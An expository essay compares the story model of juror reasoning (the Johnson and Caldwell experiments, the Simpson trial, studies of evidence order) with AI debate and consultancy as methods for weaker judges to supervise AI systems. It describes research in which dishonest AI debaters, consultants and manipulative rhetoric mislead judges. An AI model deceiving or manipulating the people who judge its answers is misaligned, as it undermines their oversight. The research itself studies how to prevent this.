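# Narrative coherence, persuasiveness and truth in jury trials and AI debate

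## Deciding what is true by listening to advocates

In a jury trial, a group of ordinary citizens decides what happened after hearing two sides that each want to win. In AI debate, a newer procedure, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable or less capable judge picks one. Researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. In both settings, the fact-finder (the person or group that decides) cannot see the truth and depends on advocates who may gain by misleading.

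The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the story model of jurors, which many social scientists accept. According to this model, jurors turn the evidence into a narrative and match that narrative to a verdict. In some experiments on AI debate, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Both lines of research bear on when skill at telling a convincing story helps a fact-finder reach the truth and when it gets in the way.

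An invented dispute shows the difficulty. Mara's garden fence has come down overnight and lies in the lane outside, and she blames her neighbour Owen. She says that they quarrelled about parking that afternoon and he drove off angry, that she heard an engine and then a crash around ten, and that his van had a dented bumper in the morning. Owen says that he was in bed by ten, that he got the dent in a car park months ago, and that he has no idea why the fence fell. Mara's account is more complete, running from motive to act to result, but it is false. The posts were rotten, and a strong wind blew the fence over just as a stranger drove past. The only useful clue is the dull fact that the fence fell outwards, whereas a van hitting it from the lane would have pushed it into the garden.

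### What a juror receives

The Ninth Circuit's *1.11 Outline of Trial*, a model instruction for judges to read to jurors, describes the order of an American federal criminal trial. Each side may begin with an opening statement, which is not evidence and only outlines what that side expects the evidence to show. U.S. Courts' *Differences Between Opening Statements & Closing Arguments* describes the opening as a road map. The government then presents its evidence, and the defence may cross-examine the government's witnesses. If the defence offers evidence, the government may cross-examine the defence's witnesses. After closing arguments and the judge's instructions on the law, the jurors withdraw to deliberate. Each side can therefore address jurors directly once before the evidence and once after it.

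The evidence presented between those speeches is hard to follow as an account of what happened. In *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, Hastie and Pennington (1996) describe a mass of evidence that reaches jurors in a jumbled sequence, because each witness supplies only his or her own pieces of the past. Some critical events had no available witness. Motives are always uncertain, and the rules of evidence sometimes exclude information about them altogether. A statement may make sense only in light of several others.

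Hastie and Pennington discuss the trial in which a jury acquitted the former football player O.J. Simpson of murdering Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman. Prosecutors had no eyewitnesses and no weapon. They offered one timeline, in which Simpson left his houseguest at 9:36 p.m., killed both victims at about 10:15 and walked out to an airport limousine at 11:01. The defence had several accounts available, including one in which a racist detective planted blood and another in which careless technicians contaminated the samples. The same bloodstains fit all of these accounts. Hastie and Pennington also note that the prosecution committed early to a detailed story of the investigation, and the defence then exposed many small inconsistencies in it. The defence's own opening statement rambled, partly, they suggest, to avoid committing to details too soon.

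The same piece of evidence can fit two opposite stories. Griffin's *Narrative, Truth, and Trial* (2013) discusses the case of Julie Jensen, who died of poisoning in Wisconsin in 1998. Ten days earlier, she had given a neighbour a sealed letter for the police, naming her husband Mark as the "first suspect" if anything happened to her. Prosecutors treated the letter as the words of a frightened woman. The defence argued that she was in despair over her husband's affair, wrote the letter to frame him and killed herself. A jury convicted him in 2008, and one juror called the letter a "clear road map". Griffin thinks murder may well be the most plausible story, but doubts whether that amounts to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

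### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, sets out the rules of the AI version. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most useful true information, and each agent is rewarded in training only for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that claim holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

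Their example of counting prime numbers shows how this could work with a judge far weaker than the debaters. Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous number, which the judge cannot check by counting. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and Bob names a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after a modest number of rounds they are arguing only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. More generally, let H be the judge's decision procedure. When an agent answers question q with a supporting statement x and nobody replies, it needs only an x for which H(q, x) is "yes". With an opponent, it needs an x for which H(q, x, y) is "yes" whatever reply y the opponent chooses. Each further exchange adds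 another statement for the agent to find and another reply for it to withstand. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. Without an opponent, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

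The judge in that proof never misjudges a step, but people do, so the central claim is empirical, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence for it was slight. In informal games, two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and lying proved very difficult. In a computer experiment, a program acting as judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. In that version the liar had to name a false digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. The Simpson defence had some of the same freedom, because it needed only reasonable doubt and did not have to commit to one alternative account.

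Irving and colleagues saw courts as a useful comparison and wanted to know more about when legal arguments reach the truth. They also noted that their debate scheme differs from a trial. Debaters may choose which answer to defend, and both may defend the same one, so neither has to lie. A debater can also win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's points. They were unsure how well that rule suits arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, as circumstantial cases do. They worried about belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and acknowledged that training a very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous.

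Later experimenters mostly assign the sides, one right and one wrong, which makes debate more like a trial. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy to compare with debate. In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert who argues for an assigned answer. The answer is assigned at random and is correct half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of current training methods, in which people rate a model's answers and may reward the ones that merely sound true. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the experts could read and the judges could not, apart from short quotations. With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

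### Coherence, persuasiveness and evidential support

People use "convincing" for at least three different things. One is coherence, which is a property of an account. For Hastie and Pennington, a story is coherent to the extent that it is consistent, plausible and complete. A consistent story doesn't contradict itself or evidence the juror believes. A plausible story fits what the juror knows about how things usually go, and a complete one has no missing parts, including motives. Hastie and Pennington treat coverage, the amount of the evidence that a story explains, separately. Mara does well on coherence, and Owen fails on completeness.

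Persuasiveness is an advocate's success with a particular judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measure it as the share of questions on which the judge picks the advocate's assigned answer. Because some answers are easier to defend, they have the two debaters swap sides and average the results. This measure can be calculated without knowing the right answers. Coherence may make an advocate persuasive, but so may confidence, flattery or length. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss science and logic questions with an AI adviser. When participants never learned the right answers, they went along 48% of the time with an adviser that had always been wrong and 38% of the time with one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues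 count the two as equally persuasive.

Evidential support is a relation between a claim and the evidence, and it does not depend on how anyone tells the story. One way to express it is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the chance of a dented bumper is 60% if Owen hit the fence and 20% if he did not, since old vans collect dents. The ratio is 3 in Mara's favour. Suppose also that the chance of the fence falling outwards is 5% if a van hit it from the lane and 60% if it fell for some other reason. That ratio is 12 in Owen's favour. If the two clues are independent, together they favour Owen by four to one. The quarrel and the engine noise are also some evidence, but most quarrels about parking end without a collision. A listener who is following the story may give little thought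 to the direction of the fall.

Coherence still bears on truth. An account that contradicts itself cannot be true as it stands, and a plausible one starts out more likely to be true. But a missing motive or a gap in the sequence of events can make a true account less coherent without making it any less probable.

### Why trials rarely reveal the right answer

We know Mara is wrong because it is a premise of the example. Researchers call a correct answer that they know and the fact-finder does not the ground truth, and real trials seldom have one. Spencer (2006) notes in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* that "correct verdict" can mean either the verdict the law requires on the evidence presented or the one a rational observer with perfect information would reach. If the evidence against a guilty defendant is weak, acquittal is correct in the first sense but not the second. Griffin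 similarly distinguishes factual from legal truth, since courts exclude even reliable evidence if the police obtained it unconstitutionally.

Later corrections help only a little. Appeals in the United States generally deal with procedural errors, according to *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse*, and exonerations usually follow something exceptional, such as compelling new evidence. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* points out that release from a wrongful conviction does not automatically establish innocence. Known errors are also a poor sample of all errors, because they come from cases in which new evidence happened to surface.

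Spencer got around this problem by comparing the jury's verdict with a second opinion. In two American studies, trial judges recorded the verdict they would have given, and they agreed with the jury in 80% of cases from the 1950s and 77% of cases from 2000–2001. Chance alone would have produced about 62% agreement. If judge and jury are each right with probability p and err independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting that equal to 0.77 gives p = 0.87. Spencer argues that this is probably too high, because judge and jury hear the same misleading evidence and so tend to make the same mistakes. The equation also allows p = 0.13, because judge and jury agree when both are wrong as well as when both are right. The method estimates only average accuracy over many cases and cannot identify which verdicts were wrong.

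Most experimenters therefore study mock jurors, research participants who give verdicts on simulated or summarised trials, and ask what changes those verdicts. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes a typical design, in which Hastie and Pennington varied the order of the evidence and compared how often people convicted. If the order alone changes the verdict, some verdicts must be wrong, because the evidence is the same, but the experiment cannot show which. One exception is *Estimating Juror Accuracy, Juror Ability, and the Relationship Between Them* (2011), which scored 1,318 adults on five short cases, though "correct" there meant in accordance with the judge's instructions on the law. Bornstein and Greene's review, *Jury Decision Making*, concludes that juries generally weigh evidence well. That may be so, but it is a judgement about how jurors respond to evidence more than a count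 of true and false verdicts.

Debate experimenters avoid the problem by choosing questions with known answers. In the reading tests that Michael and colleagues used, everyone who had unlimited time with the story picked the same answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came closer to a trial by having AI debaters accuse different suspects in detective puzzles with published solutions. They added manipulative rhetoric sometimes to the case against the real culprit and sometimes to the case against an innocent suspect, so they could measure both whether it swayed the judges and whether it affected their accuracy. A mock-jury study without a known culprit can measure only the first. Known answers also matter to fact-finders, though jurors normally don't get them. When Jones and colleagues showed participants the right answer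 after each conversation, people followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%.

### Two claims to test

One claim from the research on juries is that jurors choose the most coherent story rather than the best-supported one. Hastie puts the first part strongly, writing that the story a juror constructs determines the verdict. The second part, that jurors don't choose the best-supported story, goes further than the story model, which gives weight to how much of the evidence a story covers. Griffin also believes that jurors assemble rival stories and then test them against the evidence more analytically. The claim is therefore interesting only where the most coherent story is not the best-supported one, as with the fence, and it needs evidence about what fact-finders do in such cases.

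The other claim comes from Khan and colleagues, who report that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants make them less accurate. In each debate, one debater is right and the other is wrong, so when both become more persuasive, accuracy rises only if the extra skill helps the correct debater more. Irving and colleagues' central claim gives a reason to expect that it would. The fence example gives some reason for doubt, because Owen is right but does not know why. He could become a far better speaker and still lose, unless he also thought to ask which way the fence had fallen.

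## How jurors build a story and match it to a verdict

The story model describes what a single juror does before the jury deliberates. Its main assumption is that jurors base the verdict on the story they construct, not directly on the testimony. *A Cognitive Theory of Juror Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1991) divides the process into three parts: constructing a story, learning what the possible verdicts mean, and finding the verdict that fits the story best.

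### The Johnson and Caldwell case

Several of their studies used the same case, based on a real murder trial. Pennington and Hastie (1980) summarise the facts in *Representation and Inference in Juror Reasoning*. Prosecutors charged Frank Johnson with the first-degree murder of Alan Caldwell, and Johnson claimed self-defence. The two men had been drinking in the same bar one afternoon when a woman asked Johnson for a lift and he agreed. Caldwell became angry, pulled out a straight razor and threatened to kill him. Johnson went home to his wife and six children. At some point he put a fishing knife in his pocket. He said he often carried it to keep it away from the children.

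Late that evening a friend, Dennis Clemens, suggested a drink at the same bar. Johnson told him about the quarrel and was reluctant to go. They went anyway, and looked around for Caldwell's car before going in. Caldwell arrived about an hour later and the two men went outside, where Caldwell punched Johnson and knocked him against a wall. Johnson said that Caldwell then drew the razor, though some witnesses saw no razor. Johnson took out his knife, and either he stabbed Caldwell or Caldwell lunged onto the blade. The pathologist later found the razor in Caldwell's back pocket. The judge gave jurors four possible verdicts: first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter, and not guilty because of self-defence.

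### Constructing the story

A juror makes a story out of the testimony, using general knowledge of similar events, such as other bar fights, and of what any complete story contains. Pennington and Hastie call this second set of expectations an episode schema. In an episode, initiating events give someone a goal, the goal leads to actions, and the actions have consequences. An episode also includes accompanying states, such as being afraid or having a weapon to hand. Episodes can contain smaller episodes. For example, fetching a knife has its own goal and may also be one step in a plan for revenge.

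A juror can use the schema to see what is missing from a story. Everyone at the trial agreed that Johnson had a knife in his pocket, but only Johnson could say why, and a juror may not believe him. Without a goal to explain the action, the story has a gap, so the juror infers one. The two stories below combine what each side argued with the accounts of two jurors.

| Part of the episode | Murder story | Self-defence story |
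|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Caldwell threatens and humiliates Johnson | Caldwell threatens Johnson; hours later, Clemens suggests a drink |
| Goal | To get revenge | To avoid trouble, but also to go out with a friend |
| Accompanying states | Johnson is angry | Johnson is afraid of Caldwell |
| Actions | He goes home for his knife, returns to find Caldwell and stabs him | He has the knife with him, checks for Caldwell's car, and draws the knife only when Caldwell attacks |
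| Consequence | Caldwell dies, as Johnson intended | Caldwell lunges onto the knife and dies |

Sixty people from a Boston jury pool watched a three-hour film re-enacting the trial, then each gave an individual verdict and talked aloud about it. Pennington and Hastie mapped two of these accounts in detail, one from a juror who firmly favoured first-degree murder and one from a juror who firmly favoured self-defence. Both jurors included the same four episodes up to the return to the bar (the threat, the time at home, the taking of the knife and the return), but they differed over what caused what.

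The murder juror imagined being in Johnson's position and reasoned that someone who had faced a razor in that bar would go back only for revenge. This juror also considered whether Johnson had returned out of pride, but rejected the idea because a man acting from pride would not need a knife. The self-defence juror noticed that Johnson had spent time with his family and eaten supper, which suggested he was calm. This juror reasoned that a man who went home to fetch a weapon for revenge would have gone straight back, and concluded that Johnson took the knife because he was afraid and went to the bar because his friend asked him and he liked the place. In this version, the invitation starts a second chain of events, separate from the threat. The two jurors' stories already differed widely before they reached the fight, which was the part of the evidence that the witnesses disputed.

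### Learning the verdicts and finding a match

Jurors learn what the verdicts mean from the judge's instructions, usually at the end of the trial. They hear a lot of abstract material once and have to remember it. Pennington and Hastie (1987) suggest in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* that a juror stores each verdict as a list of features concerning identity, mental state, circumstances and actions. Some features must all be present, while others are alternatives. These features correspond quite closely to the parts of an episode in a story. For example, a required mental state corresponds to something like a character's goal.

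In the final stage the juror compares the story with these lists. First-degree murder requires premeditation, which is present in the murder story because Johnson forms his plan hours before the fight, but absent from the self-defence story. Some comparisons need more thought, such as whether Johnson being pinned against a wall counts as being "unable to escape". If the accepted story does not satisfy every feature of a guilty verdict beyond reasonable doubt, the juror should presume innocence and acquit.

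The stages overlap, because jurors also use stories to interpret the law. *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington's paper of advice to judges, describes a self-defence instruction that said a defendant must "exhaust all means to avoid combat". Jurors interpreted it by imagining what the defendant should have done earlier in the day. They frequently concluded that he should never have been at the scene and so had lost the right to claim self-defence, which is not what the instruction meant. Jurors' beliefs from before the trial also interfere. Many people think of kidnapping as taking a child and demanding a ransom, and jurors convict less often when a crime is legally kidnapping but does not fit that pattern.

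### What makes a juror accept a story

According to Hastie and Pennington, a juror accepts a story based on its coverage and coherence, which also affect the juror's confidence. The murder story covers the knife and the return to the bar, and it is consistent with the razor being in Caldwell's pocket. It fits less well with Johnson's reluctance to go out. The self-defence story covers the reluctance, but it needs an explanation of how a razor that Caldwell was using ended up back in his pocket. Johnson's check for Caldwell's car fits either story, since he might have been avoiding Caldwell or looking for him.

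Coherence combines consistency, plausibility and completeness, and completeness depends heavily on motives and plans. A story is less complete when important links are missing or coincidental. This counts against the self-defence story, in which Johnson happens to have a knife on the night he happens to meet Caldwell again. In the murder story, he has the knife because he expects to meet Caldwell. But people who often carry a knife will sometimes have it with them when a fight starts, and the true story would then contain this kind of coincidence.

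Uniqueness affects confidence because a juror who finds both stories coherent should be less sure of either, which helps the defendant in a criminal trial. A juror may also acquit without a rival story. Some Simpson jurors seem to have done so because they thought important parts of the prosecution's story were vague or incomplete. Hastie and Pennington shared one of the jurors' doubts, about whether Simpson could have cleaned up, changed and come to the door in about six minutes.

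The last influence on confidence is goodness of fit, meaning how well the accepted story matches the best available verdict. A juror could be certain that Caldwell had Johnson against a wall and still be unsure whether that satisfies the law of self-defence.

### Do jurors choose coherence over support?

In the story model, jurors weigh how much of the evidence a story covers, and they judge its consistency partly against the evidence too. The model therefore does not by itself support the claim that jurors choose the most coherent story over the best-supported one. That claim may come partly from short summaries of the theory. Pennington and Hastie's 1987 summary, for instance, says that jurors usually accept the story they find more coherent and does not mention coverage.

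Coverage is still a weaker test than the likelihood ratio. A juror judging coverage asks whether a story can explain an item of evidence, but judging support also requires asking how probable that item would be if the story were false. Both of the Johnson stories can explain the knife. Suppose, using invented figures, that Johnson would certainly have taken the knife if he was bent on revenge. If he otherwise carried it on half of his evenings out, the ratio is 2 in favour of the murder story. If he otherwise carried it on one evening in ten, the ratio is 10. A juror who is satisfied that the murder story explains the knife may never ask how often Johnson carried it. Uniqueness partly corrects for this, but only if the juror has noticed that the other story explains the knife too.

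Hastie and Pennington make a more specific criticism of jurors in their advice to judges. They compare jurors with an ideal evaluator of evidence and conclude that jurors give too much weight to a story's consistency and plausibility, and too little to the credibility of the sources and the strength of the chains of inference that lead from the evidence to a conclusion. For example, to infer from the knife that Johnson intended to kill, a juror must accept that he took it on purpose that evening, that he had Caldwell in mind, and that he meant to kill him and not just scare him off. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A juror could easily overlook this accumulated doubt when each step follows naturally from the last.

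Hastie and Pennington present this as an implication of their research and do not estimate the size of the error. They recommend that judges' instructions emphasise witness credibility and the strength of inferences. They also watched four trial judges work through two of the cases they had given to mock jurors. The judges constructed stories too, but spent much more time on credibility and inference. They already knew the law, so they looked for evidence on the points that would decide the verdict, and they often finished by comparing the case with earlier ones, such as a typical barroom brawl. A sample of four judges can only suggest a difference, and Hastie and Pennington still expect well-formed narratives to influence judges.

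Jurors also differ in how they reason. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* describes a range of approaches. At one end, people draw selectively on the evidence to build a single story, without acknowledging contrary evidence or other possibilities. Others construct several stories, each with its own verdict, and test them against the evidence and each other. Those who relied on a single story tended to choose more extreme verdicts and to be very certain of them. The claim that jurors choose coherence over evidential support fits this group fairly well but is wrong about the others.

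### What jurors say about their decisions

The earliest full test of the model was an interview study, Pennington and Hastie's *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986). People from jury pools watched a filmed murder trial and gave individual verdicts. Interviewers then questioned them at length about the evidence, the meaning of the verdicts and the procedures they were supposed to follow. Participants described the evidence as stories, and people who chose different verdicts told different stories. Their understanding of what the verdicts meant and how to apply the standard of proof did not vary with their choice of verdict in the same way.

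The participants who acquitted were not those with the strictest idea of reasonable doubt, which suggests that the disagreement over the verdict did not come from different ideas of that standard. Participants may still have misunderstood the law, since people on both sides could have made the same mistakes.

A correlation between stories and verdicts also does not show which came first. A juror might decide that Johnson is guilty and then think of a story to justify it. Pennington and Hastie acknowledge this in a chapter of Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993). They add that the interviews could not show whether people would form stories without being asked about the case. A later memory test suggested that they do. To show that stories influence verdicts, however, Pennington and Hastie had to change how easy each story was to construct, which they did by changing the order of the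 evidence.

*The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model* describes a computer program, based on a theory of explanation from the philosophy of science, that produced the same verdicts as participants when given their stories. The stories evidently contained enough information to determine the verdicts. But this finding has a similar limitation, because the program would have produced the same verdicts if people had shaped their stories to suit verdicts they already favoured.

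The later work on civil cases examined people's reasoning while they were deciding. Hastie (1999), in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, had 20 psychology students each read a case and think aloud while deciding whether a large company was liable for punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. Three research assistants then classified the students' comments. Fifteen students relied mainly on a chronological narrative of the evidence, three worked through the legal requirements, two did something else, and none mainly listed arguments for and against.

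The materials did not include a ready-made story, so the students had to supply many of the links themselves. These were usually motives, and the most common among students who found the company liable was corporate greed. Twelve of the 20 also considered whether the company's conduct had caused the injury, although the instructions did not explicitly ask them to. Seven of those 12 imagined events without that conduct, asking, for example, whether the assault in the shopping mall would still have happened with more guards. This is a sensible test, and it shows that people who reason through stories may also examine them critically.

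The participants were less careful about the law, and only one of the 20 fully considered every legal requirement. Hastie had set out a typical sequence for deciding liability for punitive damages, from a narrative of the events through causation to recklessness and malice. He concluded that most jurors carry out only some of these steps. The study was small, and asking people to talk through a case may encourage them to tell it in order. But people in the earlier interviews, who came from real jury pools and discussed a different kind of case, also usually gave a narrative.

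### Plausibility depends on experience

Jurors find a story plausible to the extent that it fits their beliefs about how the world works, which vary with their experience. Hastie uses this to explain why Black and white Americans reacted so differently to the Simpson verdict. The defence story about a racist detective planting evidence was easier to construct and believe for people who knew many other stories of police misconduct. He writes that most African Americans had experienced bad encounters with the justice system themselves or had close relatives who had.

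Some evidence from the jury itself supports this explanation. After the trial, jurors described police errors and misconduct they knew of, including false arrests of relatives. Jurors also reported that at least one of the two initial votes for guilt came from one of the two white jurors. The explanation does not fit perfectly, because few of the incidents people knew about involved framing a suspect. Hastie and Pennington note that most involved things like brutality or arrests without good cause.

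They doubt that this difference amounts to unreasonable bias. Nobody knows how often the police plant evidence, so nobody can say whose starting assumption is more accurate. If one juror starts by giving the planting story odds of 1 to 10 and another gives it 1 to 100, their final odds will still differ by a factor of ten even if they agree about the strength of every item of evidence. An advocate could therefore persuade one and not the other, though neither had made a mistake in reasoning.

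Jurors' experience also influenced how they interpreted Simpson's history of domestic violence, which prosecutors offered as evidence of motive. One juror thought that a man capable of extreme rage would have shown it more often than every four or five years. Another attributed the incidents to drinking. These jurors found no motive linking the violence to the murders, so they left the violence out of their stories. Hastie and Pennington conclude that one cannot predict the effect of a piece of evidence without knowing what part it plays in a juror's story.

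They describe their analysis of the trial as speculative, and they had only sketchy information about the jurors, but they believe the model would have predicted the acquittal if they had known more. This claim is hard to assess because a theory that allows jurors to construct many different stories can fit almost any verdict afterwards. The theory is easier to test when researchers control the evidence, or when they find out a juror's story before they learn the verdict.

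### Rival accounts and the limits of the model

An older view is that jurors weigh each item of evidence and add up the results. On this view a juror has something like a meter of belief in guilt, which each witness moves up or down. One common version takes a weighted average:

belief in guilt = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here, s is how strongly an item of evidence points towards guilt, and w is how much it matters to the juror. If jurors thought like this, they would probably remember the evidence as points for and against, but in the interviews they recalled it as stories. The formula also doesn't work well for evidence whose meaning depends on other evidence. For example, Johnson's knife is a strong sign of a plan if he rarely carried it and a weak one if he carried it most days.

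Jurors might instead follow Bayes' theorem, at least roughly, starting with some odds of guilt and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of each new item of evidence. The theorem can handle related evidence, but each ratio must then take account of everything the juror has already heard. The witnesses who saw no razor and the razor in Caldwell's pocket both bear on whether he drew it, so a juror should not multiply the two ratios as if they were unrelated. Hastie and Pennington report that most studies of mock jurors do not support the Bayesian account of how people decide. The theorem may still be the right standard for judging how well they decide.

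Hastie says averaging models have described jurors better than Bayesian ones. He thinks averaging models may capture the overall pattern of a juror's judgments, while the story model describes the thinking that produces it. If so, an averaging formula could predict verdicts even though jurors were constructing stories.

Another explanation is that jurors simply react to details that trigger their prejudices. Hastie and Pennington admit that this is difficult to rule out in the Simpson case. They reject it mainly because of what jurors told reporters afterwards. This is weak evidence, because few people would tell a reporter that prejudice had decided their vote.

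Hastie and Pennington say their research on the model mainly covered typical criminal cases and that they had not studied extremely violent or racially charged ones, so the Simpson trial falls outside the range they had tested. Almost all of their mock jurors followed the explanation-based strategy, but a few did not seem to carry out every part of it. In their chapter in Klein's collection, Pennington and Hastie also describe situations in which they would expect people to use a simpler process. An experienced doctor may recognise a familiar illness at once, without constructing an explanation. And when someone has only a few independent pieces of evidence to place on a single, known scale, Pennington and Hastie think an averaging model describes the process adequately.

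Some AI debates may be closer to that last situation than to a murder trial. In Michael and colleagues' reading-comprehension debates, the judge chose between two stated answers with the help of short quotations, and a judge in that position might simply weigh the quotations. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the judge had to decide which suspect committed the crime in a detective puzzle. That judge has more need for a story with a motive and a sequence of events.

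## Experiments on how stories change verdicts and the reading of evidence

Pennington and Hastie's interviews did not establish whether jurors reach verdicts through stories or choose a verdict and then find a story to justify it. In 1988 they published two experiments on this question, both using the Johnson and Caldwell case.

### A surprise memory test

OnFiction, a blog about the psychology of fiction, describes the experiment on memory. Participants read 119 statements based on the trial. Some statements belonged to the prosecution's story, some to the defence's, some to both and some to neither. After giving a verdict, participants took a surprise memory test in which they had to recognise statements they had read.

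People who voted guilty recognised more statements from the prosecution's story than people who acquitted. They also claimed to recognise more sentences that were not among the 119 but could be inferred from that story. People who acquitted made the same kind of error with the defence's story. To take an invented example, a juror who convicted Johnson might remember testimony that he went home to fetch his knife, although no witness had said so. In a real jury room, that juror could use the false memory to persuade others.

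According to Hastie, people also responded to an item of evidence at different speeds, and judged its importance differently, depending on how central it was to the story and how many connections it had to other evidence.

Nobody had asked these participants to explain the case, so Pennington and Hastie concluded that people construct stories spontaneously. But the test came after the verdict, so it still could not show whether the story or the verdict came first. Participants who had voted guilty might also have been more willing to say yes to any sentence that sounded incriminating.

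### The same evidence in different orders

Pennington and Hastie then made the stories easier or harder to construct without changing the evidence. They had 130 college students listen to a recorded summary of the trial, with 50 prosecution statements followed by 50 defence statements. The students heard a judge's instructions and chose between murder and not guilty. Each side's statements came either in story order, which followed the sequence of the original events, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the real trial. The table gives the percentage of students who voted guilty.

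| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Each group would have had about 32 students if the groups were equal, and the gap between 31% and 78% is too large to plausibly be chance. On average, putting its own evidence in story order gained the prosecution about 20 percentage points and the defence about 25. Hastie cites a 1992 paper for this result in his 2008 chapter, but the result comes from the 1988 paper, which he cites for it in his 1999 article. Pennington and Hastie had already reported all four percentages at a conference in 1987.

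The experiment shows that the ease of constructing a story affects verdicts, but it doesn't show that story order makes them less accurate. The group with 78% convictions was the most accurate if Johnson murdered Caldwell and the least accurate if he acted in self-defence. A better-told story helps accuracy if it is true and harms it if it is false. When both sides' evidence moved from witness order to story order, convictions fell only from 63% to 59%, a difference that could easily be chance, so the advantages to each side seem to have roughly cancelled out.

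The case was also close, so a modest influence could change many people's minds. Order might matter much less if the evidence were one-sided. The experiment is therefore compatible with the view in *Jury Decision Making* that juries generally weigh evidence well.

Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the others, whichever verdict they chose. If uniqueness makes jurors more certain, these students should have been relatively unsure, because they had two clear stories to choose from. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this result, although they took it as a sign that the strength of the rival story matters. People may feel surer after comparing two clear accounts than after struggling to follow a muddled one. Students' ratings of the strength of each side's case fit the idea of uniqueness better, because they depended partly on how the other side had ordered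 its evidence.

An opening statement may give an advantage similar to that of story order. Hastie reports an unpublished experiment in which 75% of mock jurors convicted after an opening statement that previewed the prosecution's story, and 40% after one that previewed the defence's. These percentages correspond exactly to 15 and 8 out of 20, so the experiment was probably very small. He also writes that a weak defence story is worse than none. In his laboratory, conviction rates were 42–45% with no defence story and 48–54% with a weak one, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Other researchers have found something similar, so he may be right, but his own data show only that a weak story did not help.

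### Judging once or after each item

In a 1992 experiment, Pennington and Hastie again made stories easier or harder to construct, this time by presenting the evidence either in story order or grouped by issue. The order affected verdicts and how much difference information about credibility made. Participants remembered the evidence equally well in every condition, so forgetting does not explain the result. They could still have understood the evidence less well when it was grouped by issue, which is close to the story model's own explanation.

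Two further experiments in the 1992 paper varied when people gave their judgments. When participants made one overall judgment at the end of the case, they behaved as the story model predicts. When they made a judgment after each block of evidence, an adjustment model described them better. In that kind of model, a person starts with some belief and moves it towards whatever each new item suggests:

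new belief = old belief + w × (s − old belief)

Here, s is the level of belief that the item points to, and w is the fraction of the way the person moves towards it. Suppose a juror starts at 50%, w is 0.3, a prosecution item points to 90% and a defence item points to 10%. If the prosecution's item comes first, the juror moves up to 62% and then down to about 46%. If the defence's item comes first, the juror moves down to 38% and then up to about 54%. The later item has more influence because each adjustment also reduces the effect of the earlier ones. Psychologists call this a recency effect. When early evidence has more influence, they call it a primacy effect. Under Bayes' theorem the order would make no difference. Two items with likelihood ratios of 4 and ¼ would bring the juror back to 50% either way.

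Story completeness also affected decisions more in the conditions that encouraged people to construct stories. The model may therefore describe one way people judge evidence, which they use when the task lets them consider the case as a whole.

*Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) compared judging each side's evidence piece by piece with judging it all together. In the first study, 159 people read a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother convicted of murdering her two baby sons. The Court of Appeal later ruled her convictions unsafe. Each side had four pieces of evidence. Participants who judged the evidence piece by piece put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence came last. Among those who saw each side's evidence all together, the order of the two sides made no reliable difference. In a second study,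 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all together. Their final estimates were 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence did, again not a reliable difference.

These results are consistent with the 1992 finding that the timing of judgments changes how people combine evidence. But Qiao and Lagnado did not set out to choose between the two models, and they varied which side went first, whereas Pennington and Hastie had varied the order within each side's case. The participants who saw whole sets of evidence also gave an estimate between the two sets, so they judged more than once. About 39 of them saw each order, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

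Other experiments conflict on whether it is better to go first or last. *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982), by D. C. Pennington (not Nancy Pennington), found a primacy effect in an experiment designed to keep the structure of a criminal trial. Lawyers have a reason to expect this effect because, as Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* explains, a listener who adopts the story in an opening statement may accept later facts that fit it and minimise those that don't.

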